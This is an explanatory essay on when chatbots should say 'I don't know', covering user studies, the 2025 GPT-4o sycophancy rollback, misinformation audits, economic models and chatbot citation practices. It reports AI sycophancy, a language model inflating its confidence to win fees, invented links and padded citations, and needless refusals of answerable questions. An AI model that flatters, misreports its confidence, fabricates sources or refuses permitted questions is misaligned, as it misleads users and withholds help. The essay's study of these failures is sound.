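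Refusing some questions did not make a system's remaining answers more believable. Participants rated the definite answers of the refusing systems as no more accurate or confident than those of the system that never refused. They were right to give the refusing systems no extra credit, because the researchers had rotated the refusals among the questions, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The experiment leaves open whether people would come to trust a system whose refusals did weed out its errors.

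Disliking individual refusals also didn't lead participants to rate the system as a whole lower. At the end, the five groups gave it similar ratings on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. However, people with a strong "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a weak need for closure.

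Participants seemed to approve of refusing in principle. Their average agreement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information was 4.12 out of 5, assuming the paper reports the raw score for this item, which it marks as reverse-coded. RLHF uses neither that opinion nor the overall ratings, because it trains models on choices between individual answers.

Votes by ordinary users show an even stronger dislike of a different kind of refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites Stefan Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for ordinary responses. Many of those voters presumably wanted something the model could have supplied, so the figure is a poor guide to how people would vote on "I don't know" when the model lacks the fact they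 asked for.

### When people welcome "I don't know"

Professionals who used an assistant called AVA for their own work viewed abstention much more favourably. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, which answers questions on policy and development from a library of World Bank reports. Before AVA shows an answer, one of its models checks how many of the claims have direct support in the reports and how well the sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA instead shows a message that it doesn't know, with a short reason and suggestions for other ways to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in a field study in 2025, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

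Most interviewees preferred an explicit "I don't know" to a speculative answer. One researcher took this as a sign of a gap in the evidence and said that "'I don't know' is half of the answer to what I am looking for". Others rephrased their questions until they got a result. But two saw declining to answer as a weakness of the system, and one of them said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google".

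The interviews probably make users look more patient than they were. The interviewees were volunteers, and people who gave up on AVA because it said "I don't know" were less likely to be among them. About 73% of users never returned for a second session, though the study doesn't report how many left because AVA declined to answer. Most of the researchers also worked for the World Bank, which provides AVA.

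Still, these users had reasons to value abstention that participants in the refusal study lacked. They were drafting policies and preparing for meetings, where an invented figure could do harm. Many also knew the World Bank's reports, so they could judge what it meant when the tool found nothing in them. Someone new to the subject might conclude only that the tool had failed. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects of stakes and expertise.

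AVA's abstention rate also seems to have mattered. At first its library had about 50 reports and it abstained on 40–70% of queries. Interviewees said that repeated abstentions had led some users to switch to other tools. In July 2025 the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without lowering the standard of evidence. The abstention rate fell below 10%, and users came to see the remaining abstentions as caution. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, but it fits the finding that explaining a refusal helps more when refusals are occasional than when they are frequent.

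Users also wanted AVA to suggest a next step when it couldn't answer. One found a bare "I don't know" rude and suggested that AVA ask "do you mean?" instead. Another wanted it to ask for a year, a place or a government agency to narrow the search. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested refusals made for safety reasons and found that people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help.

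Including a next step in a refusal also has practical value, because it makes the refusal better than an answer in many more cases. In the recycling example, a wrong answer leads to a wasted 30-minute trip. A refusal that leaves the woman to search for 7 minutes is better for her only when the chatbot's answer is less than about 77% likely to be right. If the refusal includes a link that cuts the search to 2 minutes, that threshold rises to the 93% in the earlier calculation.

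### When raters are right to mark a refusal down

By the same arithmetic, an answer can be better for the user than a refusal. If the chatbot is 95% likely to give the right closing time, the woman loses an average of 1.5 minutes to wasted driving by acting on its answer, but 7 minutes if it refuses without giving a link. A rater who marked down that refusal would be acting in her interest.

Needless refusals can be very common in a cautious model. Nahar and colleagues cite HalluLens benchmark results in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted in one factual task, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. A user who met that many refusals would have good reason to prefer a model that took more chances, especially when a mistake would do little harm.

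A rater who sees "I don't know" can't see how likely the model was to be right. Marking down every refusal penalises necessary refusals as well as unnecessary ones, but rewarding every refusal would encourage a model to stop trying to answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty. This could help with hedged answers, but raters still wouldn't know whether a particular refusal was necessary.

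For questions with known answers, developers can directly set the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which a program checks each answer and "I don't know" earns its own reward. Raising or lowering that reward changed the balance between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The method needs an answer key, so developers still depend on ratings when they train a model to give advice or answer other questions with no single right answer.

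## Retention, competition and the decline of refusals

Once a model is part of a product, its developer can measure what users do as well as what raters prefer. The developer can count clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and see who comes back the next day. Developers often run *A/B tests*, in which they give different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the groups' behaviour.

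A refusal and a wrong answer affect these figures at different times. If the chatbot tells the woman in the recycling example that it doesn't know the Saturday hours, she is disappointed immediately and can easily click thumbs-down. If it wrongly tells her 5 p.m., she closes the chat satisfied. By the time she finds the gate locked, she is unlikely to go back and rate the answer, and she may never discover other errors. A company that picks the version with the best figures can therefore penalise refusals without anyone deciding to.

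### The update that won its A/B test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well on such figures, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

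In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, with help from an audience measurement firm. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because colleagues were used to judging demonstrations by whether they impressed people rather than by continued use. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

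The update was to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed the chatbot's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

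Engineers produced many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees, however, told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and happy trial users than to its testers' unease.

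The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, GG, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but the company did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

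The episode shows that users can prefer a flattering version and be more likely to return to it each day, even when it is bad enough for the company to withdraw it within four days. It is only indirect evidence about guessing on factual questions, because neither account compares HH's errors or refusals with those of other versions, and people may return to a flattering version for reasons unrelated to facts.

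At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. If HH had guessed more than its rivals and users had liked the result, those tests would probably not have stopped its release. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It did not set a maximum hallucination rate, and it has since released models that guess far more often than Google's.

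Return rates remained important to OpenAI. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Errors that nobody notices

A calculation with invented numbers shows when guessing would improve a company's figures. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *d* the share of wrong answers that users notice. The company gains *v* when a user accepts an answer, whether or not it is right. It loses *w* when a user notices an error and *r* when the chatbot refuses. On average, answering is worth

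**(p + (1 − p)(1 − d))v − (1 − p)dw.**

The first part covers right answers and unnoticed wrong ones, and the second covers the errors that users catch. Refusing is worth −r. Suppose that v = 1, w = 3 and r = 0.5, and that the model has a 30% chance of being right:

| Errors that users notice | Answers accepted | Answers caught as wrong | Value of answering | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
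| 20% | 86% | 14% | 0.44 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 37% | 63% | −1.52 | −0.5 |

The model is equally unreliable in both rows, but guessing pays in the first and costs the company dearly in the second. With these values, answering beats refusing whenever

**(1 − p)d < (v + r) / (v + w) = 0.375.**

If users notice fewer than 37.5% of errors, the company gains from answering at any *p*, even when the answer is certain to be wrong. The woman with the recycling was better off with "I don't know" unless the chatbot was at least about 93% likely to be right.

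Checking raises *d*. If an interface makes sources easy to open, users will catch more errors, and the model's guesses will do the company more harm than they would if the interface discouraged checking. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, bad press and employees' consciences, all of which give a company reasons to care about errors that don't appear in its usage figures.

### Would users leave a chatbot that said "I don't know"?

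The loss from a refusal, *r*, could be much larger than 0.5. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued this in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (The Conversation, September 2025), a response to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to reward models for abstaining. Xing wrote that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users accustomed to confident answers would probably abandon it quickly. If only one company adopted the proposal, it would then lose its users to competitors that kept guessing.

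Xing called 30% a conservative estimate and based it on the OpenAI paper's discussion of factual uncertainty in training data. But the paper doesn't estimate what share of users' questions a model should decline. Its lower bound on errors applies to arbitrary facts and to models that have only been pre-trained. Many people ask a chatbot to rewrite an email or explain a recipe, which seldom depends on such facts, and a product with web search can look up many of those facts. So the 30% figure is useful as a thought experiment, but it isn't a sound forecast of how often a chatbot would decline to answer.

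His prediction that users would leave also rests on weak evidence. Xing mentioned an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that showed confident ones. That is suggestive, but people can look at a display less often without abandoning it. People rate individual refusals poorly, but in the refusal study they rated the system as a whole about the same whether or not it refused. The strongest support comes from interviews about AVA, the World Bank's assistant. Interviewees said some users had switched to other tools because of repeated abstentions when the abstention rate was 40–70%.

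ChatGPT's history doesn't settle the question. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, declined more factual questions than OpenAI's older o3 model, and Turley warned in his October message that the new version wasn't connecting with users. But GPT-5 was also less flattering, and the users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, not that it said "I don't know". OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

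Later losses are also hard to blame on caution. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that keeping subscribers remained a challenge. It attributed the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses.

Some relatively careful products grew. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports an August 2025 audit in which Anthropic's Claude repeated 10% of the false claims put to it and Google's Gemini about 17%, the two lowest rates among ten chatbots. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* says Gemini went from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and credits part of the rise to new tools such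 as an image generator. Neither chatbot earned its low rate by refusing, since all ten answered every prompt. Their growth shows that a chatbot can be careful about facts and still succeed commercially, but it doesn't show how people would respond to one that often declined to answer.

An A/B test could measure how abstaining affects retention. One group of users would get a model that abstained when it was unsure, another would get the same model with instructions to guess, and the company would follow both groups for months. OpenAI and Google could run such a test, but they have little reason to publish the result.

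### What replaced the refusals

Chatbots once declined to answer prompts about false news claims roughly as often as Xing imagined. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading in the news. It puts each claim to the chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious prompt that tries to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that between August 2024 and August 2025, non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

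The third possible outcome is a response that debunks the claim. NewsGuard (2025) also published a broader failure rate that counts both refusals and falsehoods, and it fell from 49% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Correct debunks must therefore have risen from about 51% to 65%. As non-responses fell by 31 points, debunks rose by about 14 points and falsehoods by 17.

The chatbots also became less accurate when they did answer. In August 2024, about 26% of their answers (18 out of 69) repeated the falsehood, and a year later 35% did. The prompts they had previously declined may have been the hardest, which would explain some of the increase.

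Chance and the news explain some of it too. The summer's audits, including those that NewsGuard (2025) published for June and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), varied a great deal:

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

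If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found that falsehoods rose by only 2 points and debunks by 24. NewsGuard suggested that chatbots could find fact-checks more easily in July because there were fewer fast-moving stories. The fall in refusals was steadier, continuing through every audit in the table.

Commercial pressure isn't the only possible cause of that fall. The chatbots gained web access over the same period, and NewsGuard itself ties the change to search. Before then, they often declined because they had no information about events after their training data ended, while others had a policy of refusing to discuss sensitive topics at all. Search removed the main reason for abstaining, but it also exposed the chatbots to sites that propagandists had built to mislead them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) lists two changes by developers,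 giving chatbots web access and updating them to respond to more prompts. A desire to keep users may have influenced the second change, but the audits can't separate its effects from those of search.

Refusals also fell on ordinary news questions. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers tests in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier, smaller BBC study. In the BBC's part of the tests, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Answers to questions that audiences really ask therefore improved as refusals declined, but they were still poor. Across all the broadcasters, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of responses, most often with the sources.

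The latest audits suggest that chatbots handle false claims better than they did in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that chatbots repeated just over 28% of false claims in January. In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a different test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot pointed out the error.

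The chatbots also failed less often than the search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. This favored the search engines, because one good link was enough to pass, even if few users would have opened it. The result is therefore evidence against any simple claim that chatbots, by answering more questions, have left people worse informed than search engines did. But the test had no malicious prompts, so its success rate isn't comparable with those of NewsGuard's regular audits. Google also objected that questions like those in the test are rare in normal use.

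The summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the links. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and after NPR shared the ones it had failed with Microsoft, Bing no longer showed summaries for them. A search engine loses less than a chatbot does by not answering, because the user still has a page of links, so its *r* in the earlier calculation is small.

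Chatbots still refuse some questions for other reasons. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, tested chatbots on pro-China falsehoods for NewsGuard. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. NewsGuard's failure rate doesn't distinguish this censorship from caution, so it gives developers no more reason to let a chatbot say "I don't know" than an ordinary accuracy test does.

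### Three models of a market for answers

Economists and engineers have modeled whether competition would reward a company for making fewer errors. Three recent models have different results, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what users can see.

In Kumar (2025), in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, two firms sell AI models whose error rates are public. Each has a rate of false positives, which Kumar likens to hallucinations, and a rate of false negatives, which for a chatbot could mean failing to give an answer it should have given. Customers differ in which error hurts them more, and each buys the model with the lowest total cost:

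**cost = α × false positives + (1 − α) × false negatives + price,**

where α runs from 0 to 1. Kumar proves that if each firm leads on one kind of error, it earns more by extending its lead and less by fixing its weakness.

In one of his examples, firm 1 has a rate of 0.2 for both errors, while firm 2 has 0.1 for false positives and 0.3 for false negatives. Both charge 0.1 and each gets half the customers, so each earns 0.05. If firm 1 cuts its false positives to 0.15, its share of customers rises to 56%, but the two products become more alike, so the firms have to compete harder on price. Firm 1's price drops to 0.083 and its revenue to 0.046. If it had cut its false negatives to 0.15 instead, its revenue would have risen to 0.071. A firm known for answering everything could therefore lose revenue by hallucinating less, even though its customers know exactly how often it is wrong. The argument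 depends on prices, though, so it hardly applies to people who use a chatbot for free.

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, reach a more hopeful result. Their firms buy answers from a language model, can pay to verify them, and resell them to users. Users can't see how much verification a firm does, but they do see every hallucination, and they leave for good after the first one. The chance of a hallucination is

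**h = h₀ × e^(−βE),**

where h₀ is the language model's own rate, E is the effort spent on verification and β is how well that effort works. At the β of 0.7 in their example, one unit of effort cuts a 20% rate to about 10%. If a firm cares only about today's sale, it makes no effort at all. If it values future sales enough, the fear of losing customers makes it verify, and it verifies more as the share of users with a lot to lose grows. Once those users make up about a quarter of the market in the example, the firms switch to a dearer language model that hallucinates less.

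This result depends on users who notice errors and won't forgive them. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, keep the first assumption and relax the second. An AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and the user decides whether to pay it to try or to do the work herself. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or only wants the fee. In the two-period game they solve, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report of high confidence, she would attribute a failure to bad luck. An agent that expected to fail could then report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

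The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. Of the answers for which it reported at least 90% confidence, 86.8% were right outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

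The inflated reports eliminated 68% of what a trusting user would have gained from an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the model inflated its reports could have recovered less than a third of that loss, because high confidence no longer distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well enough. The experiment stated the fee in the prompt and used a formula in place of a human user, so it shows how a model responds to an explicit incentive. It did not test whether training on retention figures creates the same incentive in a commercial chatbot.

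The last two models differ on whether noticing errors is enough to keep a firm honest. It is enough if users leave after one mistake, but not if they reasonably allow for bad luck, as most people do with a tool that is usually right. Users in all three models also have more information than the woman with the recycling had, because none of the models includes a wrong answer that the user accepts and never discovers. Such answers made guessing profitable in the earlier calculation.

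### Customers who pay for reliability

Some customers notice errors and lose a lot from them. In the earlier calculation, with a 30% chance of being right and users who notice 20% of errors, answering was worth 0.44. If the loss from a noticed error rises from 3 to 10, because the customer is a law firm that would cancel a large contract, answering is worth −0.54 and refusing becomes slightly better. Xing made a similar exception to his own argument: he expected abstention to make economic sense in fields such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, where a mistake costs far more than the extra computing needed to estimate uncertainty.

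Programmers catch many errors without trying, because faulty code often fails when they run it. So a company that sells coding tools has more reason to avoid bad guesses than one that answers history questions for free. CTech's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* reported that OpenAI planned to shift its focus from consumers towards coding tools and business customers after Anthropic's success with them. But businesses also choose a supplier for its price, speed and ability, so the shift is weak evidence that they are paying for fewer hallucinations.

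In the "code red" memo that Search Engine Land described, Altman told OpenAI staff to make ChatGPT more reliable and able to handle a wider range of questions. A more capable model can do both, but if a model's knowledge stays the same, answering a wider range of questions means guessing at more of them.

Whether casual users benefit from the demands of professionals depends on how companies sell their products. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that everyone gets the same contract, so people with little at stake also receive, and pay for, verified answers. A company could instead sell verified answers to law firms and give users of its free chatbot unverified ones.

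## Answers with missing, hidden or unsupportive sources

Users have to check unverified answers themselves, and how much work that takes depends on what the screen shows them to check against. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues took 117 requests for product advice from records of real chats and entered each one three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites without logging in (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). Each chatbot showed at least one source with about 79% of its answers. They also entered the requests into Google, and 90% of the AI Overviews they could recover had sources.

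Most users of these products therefore have something to open, but it may not lead them to the evidence.

### Four ways a source can fail

An answer may show no source. In June 2025, as part of the EBU and BBC tests of news answers, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini replied that this was a misconception, perhaps picked up from science fiction films, and cited nothing. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned.

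Sources may also be hidden. ChatGPT's website puts some sources, beyond those linked in the text, in a side panel that stays closed until the user clicks "More", according to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026).

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK believable links to pages that had never existed. Some invented links pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on polarizing topics.

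In the last kind of failure, the cited page exists but doesn't support the claim. The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports and got a detailed answer with two sources, but many of the figures were in neither. Researchers use the term *citation support* to mean that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it.

These failures add different amounts of time to checking an answer. In the earlier example, the woman with the recycling would spend 2 minutes following a link to the council's page, but not 7 minutes finding the page herself. So a source in a panel she doesn't know about is as useless to her as a missing one, and a dead link leaves her with the same 7-minute search.

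An unsupportive page delays that search by 2 minutes, but it also gives her reason to doubt the answer. If she now thinks the answer is 50% likely to be wrong, instead of 20%, her expected loss rises from 6 minutes to 15 and the search becomes worthwhile. She has to open the page to learn this, because an unsupportive citation looks just like a good one until then.

### What nine chatbots displayed

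*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, April 2026) is the widest survey of how chatbots present their sources. In the first week of July 2025, the researchers asked nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, the same 30 questions on subjects from sport to literature, and collected 1,517 references from the screens. Companies have since replaced many of these versions, so the survey is better evidence of the range of designs than of how any one product looks now.

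All nine systems placed references within the text. Six also put them in a sidebar, five in a list at the end of the answer and two in a header above it. Eight displayed clickable web addresses, seven showed icons and seven included descriptive text. Five marked references with numbers, which are compact but don't show whether the source is a government office or a forum. Seven showed a preview when the user pointed at a reference, so the user could see what kind of source it was without leaving the answer.

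According to Ouyang and Narechania, links inside the text are easier to find than sources in a sidebar, but they can clutter the answer and make it harder to read. Position also affects how easily a reader can match a source to a claim. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website attached its citations to the response as a whole, so a reader given three pages and a dozen claims has to work out which page goes with which claim. Gemini tied each citation to a passage, but these passages made up only 39% of the text in a typical answer. Readers couldn't see where the rest came from, though it may still have been supported.

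Ouyang and Narechania also scored each source from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, for a maximum of 20. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average, 15.48, and the Chinese system Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. One researcher scored the sources and settled the results with the other, so small differences between systems mean little.

Qwen, another Chinese system, came second for authority but last for relevance and accuracy. This may be partly because of how the researchers scored references that didn't exist. They gave these references the lowest mark for relevance and accuracy but judged their authority from whatever details were included, so an invented article in a respected journal could score well for authority.

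These scores describe the source itself, so they can't show whether it supports the answer. An official, up-to-date page about the recycling centre could get full marks without giving its Saturday hours.

The researchers measured consistency by asking every question five times in fresh chats and counting the references. Claude gave ten each time, which they suspect was a fixed setting. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1. The counts were fairly stable for every system, although DeepSeek's varied the most.

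The number of sources an answer cites can stay stable while the sources themselves change. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question on ChatGPT's website, only 18% of the pages from the two answers combined appeared in both. The figure was 28% for Gemini and 41% for AI Overviews. Repeating a question can help with checking because it turns up new sources. Three requests to ChatGPT produced an average of 7.7 different pages, compared with 3.3 for one request. But two people who ask the same question may also see different evidence.

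### Why audits of the same chatbot disagree

These researchers looked at what users see on their screens. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, built a far larger collection through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), which let a developer's software query a model without going through the company's website or app. Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, their platform sent 651 questions about American home internet services to three APIs with web search available. They counted each link in an answer as a citation.

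| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Sonar |
| Answers | 58,590 | 26,069 | 58,590 |
| Cited pages per answer | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Answers with no citation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 95.8% |

The bottom row is not a reliable estimate of the share of unsourced answers that ordinary users get. This collection used small models for ChatGPT and Gemini, and Chen and Koudas warn that an API may not behave like the consumer app.

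The Perplexity figure shows how large the difference can be. The EBU and BBC tests, which used the free apps, counted an answer with no direct source as having a significant sourcing problem. Only 15% of Perplexity's answers had such a problem for any reason, so at most 15% lacked a link. Those tests were a year older and asked for particular broadcasters' sources, but these differences hardly explain a gap of 80 points. More likely, Perplexity's API delivers its sources separately from the text, so a count of links in the answer would miss them.

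Encarnación and colleagues compared the two routes directly. They put 401 questions to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.3 Instant for both, and ran each question three times. The questions came from two benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety. Combining their results with those of the other two studies gives these shares of ChatGPT answers that had no source even though search was available:

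| Questions | Study | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product advice | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 12% | 21% |
| SafetyBench | Encarnación and colleagues | 26% | 39% |
| Home internet | Chen and Koudas | 31% | – |
| Business software | Chen and Koudas | 65% | – |
| BBQ | Encarnación and colleagues | 68% | 53% |

The website left out sources more often than the API on two sets of questions and less often on BBQ, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't convert an API result into a website result. The choice of questions made a bigger difference. With the same model and the same route, the share of answers without a source was 26% on one benchmark and 68% on the other, and 31% for questions about home internet and 65% for questions about business software. A single figure for "ChatGPT answers without citations" is of little use without a description of the questions.

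The website and API also linked to different pages. Encarnación and colleagues pooled the links in the text from all three runs of each question, and on average only 4% of the web addresses came from both the website and the API. Some of that mismatch is ordinary variation between runs. In product tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT's website hours apart had only 18% of pages in common. The website and API had even fewer in common, 5%, although the API received each question as soon as the website had answered it.

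Neither study can show exactly why. A consumer product adds instructions and moderation that the API lacks, and ChatGPT's logged-out website didn't disclose which model it was running during the product tests. Auditors also have to decide what to count, because recording only the links in the text would turn up fewer sources than opening every panel. The sources in ChatGPT's "More" panel have no equivalent in the API, and the panel beside an AI Overview listed 7.2 pages on average, compared with 5.8 in the text.

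APIs are still useful because they can show steps that the screen hides. OpenAI's API lists the pages a search returned as well as those the answer cited. In the product tests, a search returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about 3 of them.

### Whether the page supports the answer

Software can count links, but a person usually has to read a page to judge whether it supports a claim, so tests of support are smaller and rarer. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), an early test, compared eight AI search engines and judged them all bad at citing news.

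In the EBU and BBC study, published in October 2025, journalists read 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, and found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini accounted for more than half of the problem answers, and the other three had a combined rate of about 18%.

Gemini gave no direct source in 42% of its answers. About another 30% included a link but still had a significant sourcing problem, which is about half of the answers with links.

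The wording of the broadcasters' questions may have made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often named the broadcaster but linked to another organisation or to nothing. Evaluators found this in 54% of its answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Rates also varied from 14% to 51% among the broadcasters, perhaps partly because their journalists applied the standard differently.

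Even Perplexity, which many of the broadcasters thought was good at sourcing, padded some of its source lists. In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

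A page can also support a claim without being a good reason to believe it. When Deutsche Welle asked what Nvidia is famous for, half of Gemini's sources were Nvidia's own pages. Chen and Koudas found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations for the home internet questions were to internet providers' websites. A provider's website is a sensible source for its prices, but a poor one for judging whether its service is reliable.

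Chen and Koudas also ran a rough automated check of whether cited pages supported ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the cited pages contained the name in 46% of cases. This is a lenient test, since a page can name a company without backing what the answer claims about it. Their experiments also suggest one reason citations can be a poor guide to the best evidence, which is that the order of sources can affect which ones a model cites. When they gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first but in only 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

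The EBU and BBC figures of 45% and 31% are still cited. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU included them in its call for accountability at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July. Chatbots have changed a good deal since those tests, but newer studies also find sourcing problems. A Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

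In May, Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that four leading chatbots had failed on 90% of election questions in a study by Forum AI. That figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it can't be compared with the 31%. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or choice of sources without a factual error.

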